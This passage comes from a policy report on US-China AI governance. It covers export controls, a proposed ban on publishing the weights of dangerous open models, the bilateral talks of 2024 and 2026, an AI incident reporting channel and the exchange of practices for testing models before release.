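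Such a control would be hard to agree on in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which works by consensus and includes Russia. A smaller group might do better. Hendrycks and colleagues point to the Australia Group, in which governments informally coordinate their export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. They also propose an international ban on publishing the weights of models as capable as expert virologists. Unlike an agreement among allies to license closed weights, this ban would directly address the spread of dangerous open models.

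Any such ban would need China's participation, because Chinese companies publish the strongest open models. China's proposed export controls on large models could have some of the same effect if officials used them to hold back dangerous releases, though the controls are not part of a joint agreement.

### The talks with China

Chinese officials have long suspected that American safety proposals are meant to hold China back. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), they dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic at the first formal US-China talks, in Switzerland in 2024, and turned the discussion to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security advisor, said China naturally saw American proposals for limits as "a trap". Kommersant's *Инструмент не для всех* reports that China wanted the United States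 to lift its chip restrictions at the same talks.

This supports Ding's warning that controls undermine cooperation, but the controls didn't prevent all cooperation. Later in 2024 the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Talks resumed in May 2026, while chip controls were still in force, after Mythos alarmed both governments. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could seek an agreement because its companies were winning, which fits Anthropic's view that negotiation works best from a position of strength.

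In May, Bessent said the US and China would set up a protocol "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend something similar, because neither government benefits if terrorists obtain a dangerous model. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, suggested discussing chip exports in separate meetings to improve the atmosphere.

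The September summit produced a dialogue and a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report on the White House announcement, says the announcement did not define which incidents would count or what information each side would share. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need to require their own companies to report such incidents. The channel could help contain an attack by an AI system, but the weights might already be public by the time an attack happens.

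Neither government has shown much willingness to slow down. The Center for American Progress, a think tank that favours talks on pacing, quotes Bessent as saying on 8 September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." LawAI, which studies law and AI, argues that a truce makes most sense in a close race, because both countries can then preserve the balance of power. The race model also suggests that a truce would be most valuable then, because a leader takes the greatest risks when its lead is narrow. But a small advantage gained by cheating could decide a close race, so each side would want strong proof that the other was complying.

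In November, Bessent said the United States and China had begun the new dialogue and expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. This exchange comes closer to limiting the spread of weights than anything else announced so far, because a developer can still withhold an open model before publishing it. Bessent did not say that either country would stop a company from publishing a model that failed the tests.
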